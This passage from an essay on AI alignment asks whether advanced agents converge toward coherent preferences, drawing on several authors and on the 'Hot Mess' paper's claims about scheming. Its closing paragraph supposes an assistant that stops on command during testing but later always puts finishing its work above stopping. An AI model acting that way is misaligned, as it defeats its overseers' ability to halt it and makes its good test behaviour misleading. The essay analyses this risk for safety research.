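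Even an agent that doesn't value its incoherence may have no reason to become more coherent. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1, without seeing either swap as bad. By repeating such comparisons, it could come to treat any two sums of money as equally good. Grace's puzzle is why such an agent should prefer becoming more coherent to becoming less so.

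One answer is that people consider each swap but also compare what they have now with what they had at the start, and $1 is plainly worse than $2. This is convincing for anyone who trusts that comparison more than the ones that led to the loss. Most people do, and developers would probably build a shopping assistant that does. But then the agent moves toward coherence because of a preference it already treats as more authoritative. An agent whose conflicting preferences all had equal authority would not have this reason to become coherent.

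Bales also raises a related difficulty for an agent that designs its successor. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office could train a coherent replacement who ranks contract A above B and B above C. The replacement would pay to exchange C for A, but the candidate prefers C to A and would see this as paying for a worse contract. Someone who wants to protect all their present preferences therefore has a reason not to make the replacement coherent.

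In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod argues that agents whose values depend on context would not turn themselves into expected utility maximizers, and asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into one. A commenter replies that such agents could still build maximizers without changing themselves. People are already trying to build AI systems unlike themselves. If the commenter is right, people's reluctance to become coherent would not prevent them from building coherent machines, although it might influence which ones they build.

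### Capability without coherence

Other sceptics point out that people do different things to become capable and to become coherent. Someone who wants to get more done might take a course, earn money or befriend powerful people, whereas resolving inner conflicts might involve long walks spent thinking about what they have really wanted over the years. The two pursuits compete for time, and a person can spend a lifetime working through inner conflicts without accomplishing much else.

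Difficult work requires consistency. A founder who changes the company's purpose every week will not finish a product. AI developers want systems that can complete long projects, so there is good reason to expect those systems to be consistent within a project. But it doesn't follow that they will have one ranking of everything. An accountant can keep flawless books all year without knowing whether she would rather have more pay or more time off. A company might run thousands of copies of a model, each pursuing its own assignment consistently, even if no single set of preferences explains what they all do.

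### Does danger require coherence?

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* reports that Hägele and colleagues conclude that flaws in what training rewards deserve relatively more concern than coherent scheming. It adds that their measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. In a discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that they had studied only one aspect of coherence and had overstated some of the implications.

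A more basic objection is that an agent can do great harm without being coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that comparisons with people and animals reveal much about AI, because AI develops so differently, and does not find the prospect of an incoherent superintelligence reassuring anyway. People show framing effects and violate the independence axiom, yet they largely determine which other species survive. A company can clear a gorilla's forest even if its board has circular preferences. On this view, we should ask how much influence a system has and whether anyone can correct it.

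Incoherence wastes effort. Grace compares an incoherent agent to two people who take turns driving a car and want to go to different places, so they get less far than either would alone. But an incoherent agent can still do harm, and a capable enough one can achieve a lot even if it wastes half its effort.

If convergence is weak, developers cannot safely assume either that an advanced system will pursue a single goal or that its conflicting aims will keep it harmless. Arbital predicts coherence but still warns developers not to let a safety plan depend on it without a fallback. A partly converged system may act consistently in the kind of work it was trained for and unpredictably elsewhere. A safety test that describes a situation one way may then reveal little about how the system will act when the same situation is described differently.

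Slow convergence would give developers more time to find problems, but it could also make early good behaviour misleading. Suppose an assistant has two goals, finishing its work and stopping when told to, and the situation determines which takes priority. It might stop every time during testing. It could later resolve the conflict by always putting stopping first or always putting finishing first, and either choice would make it more coherent.
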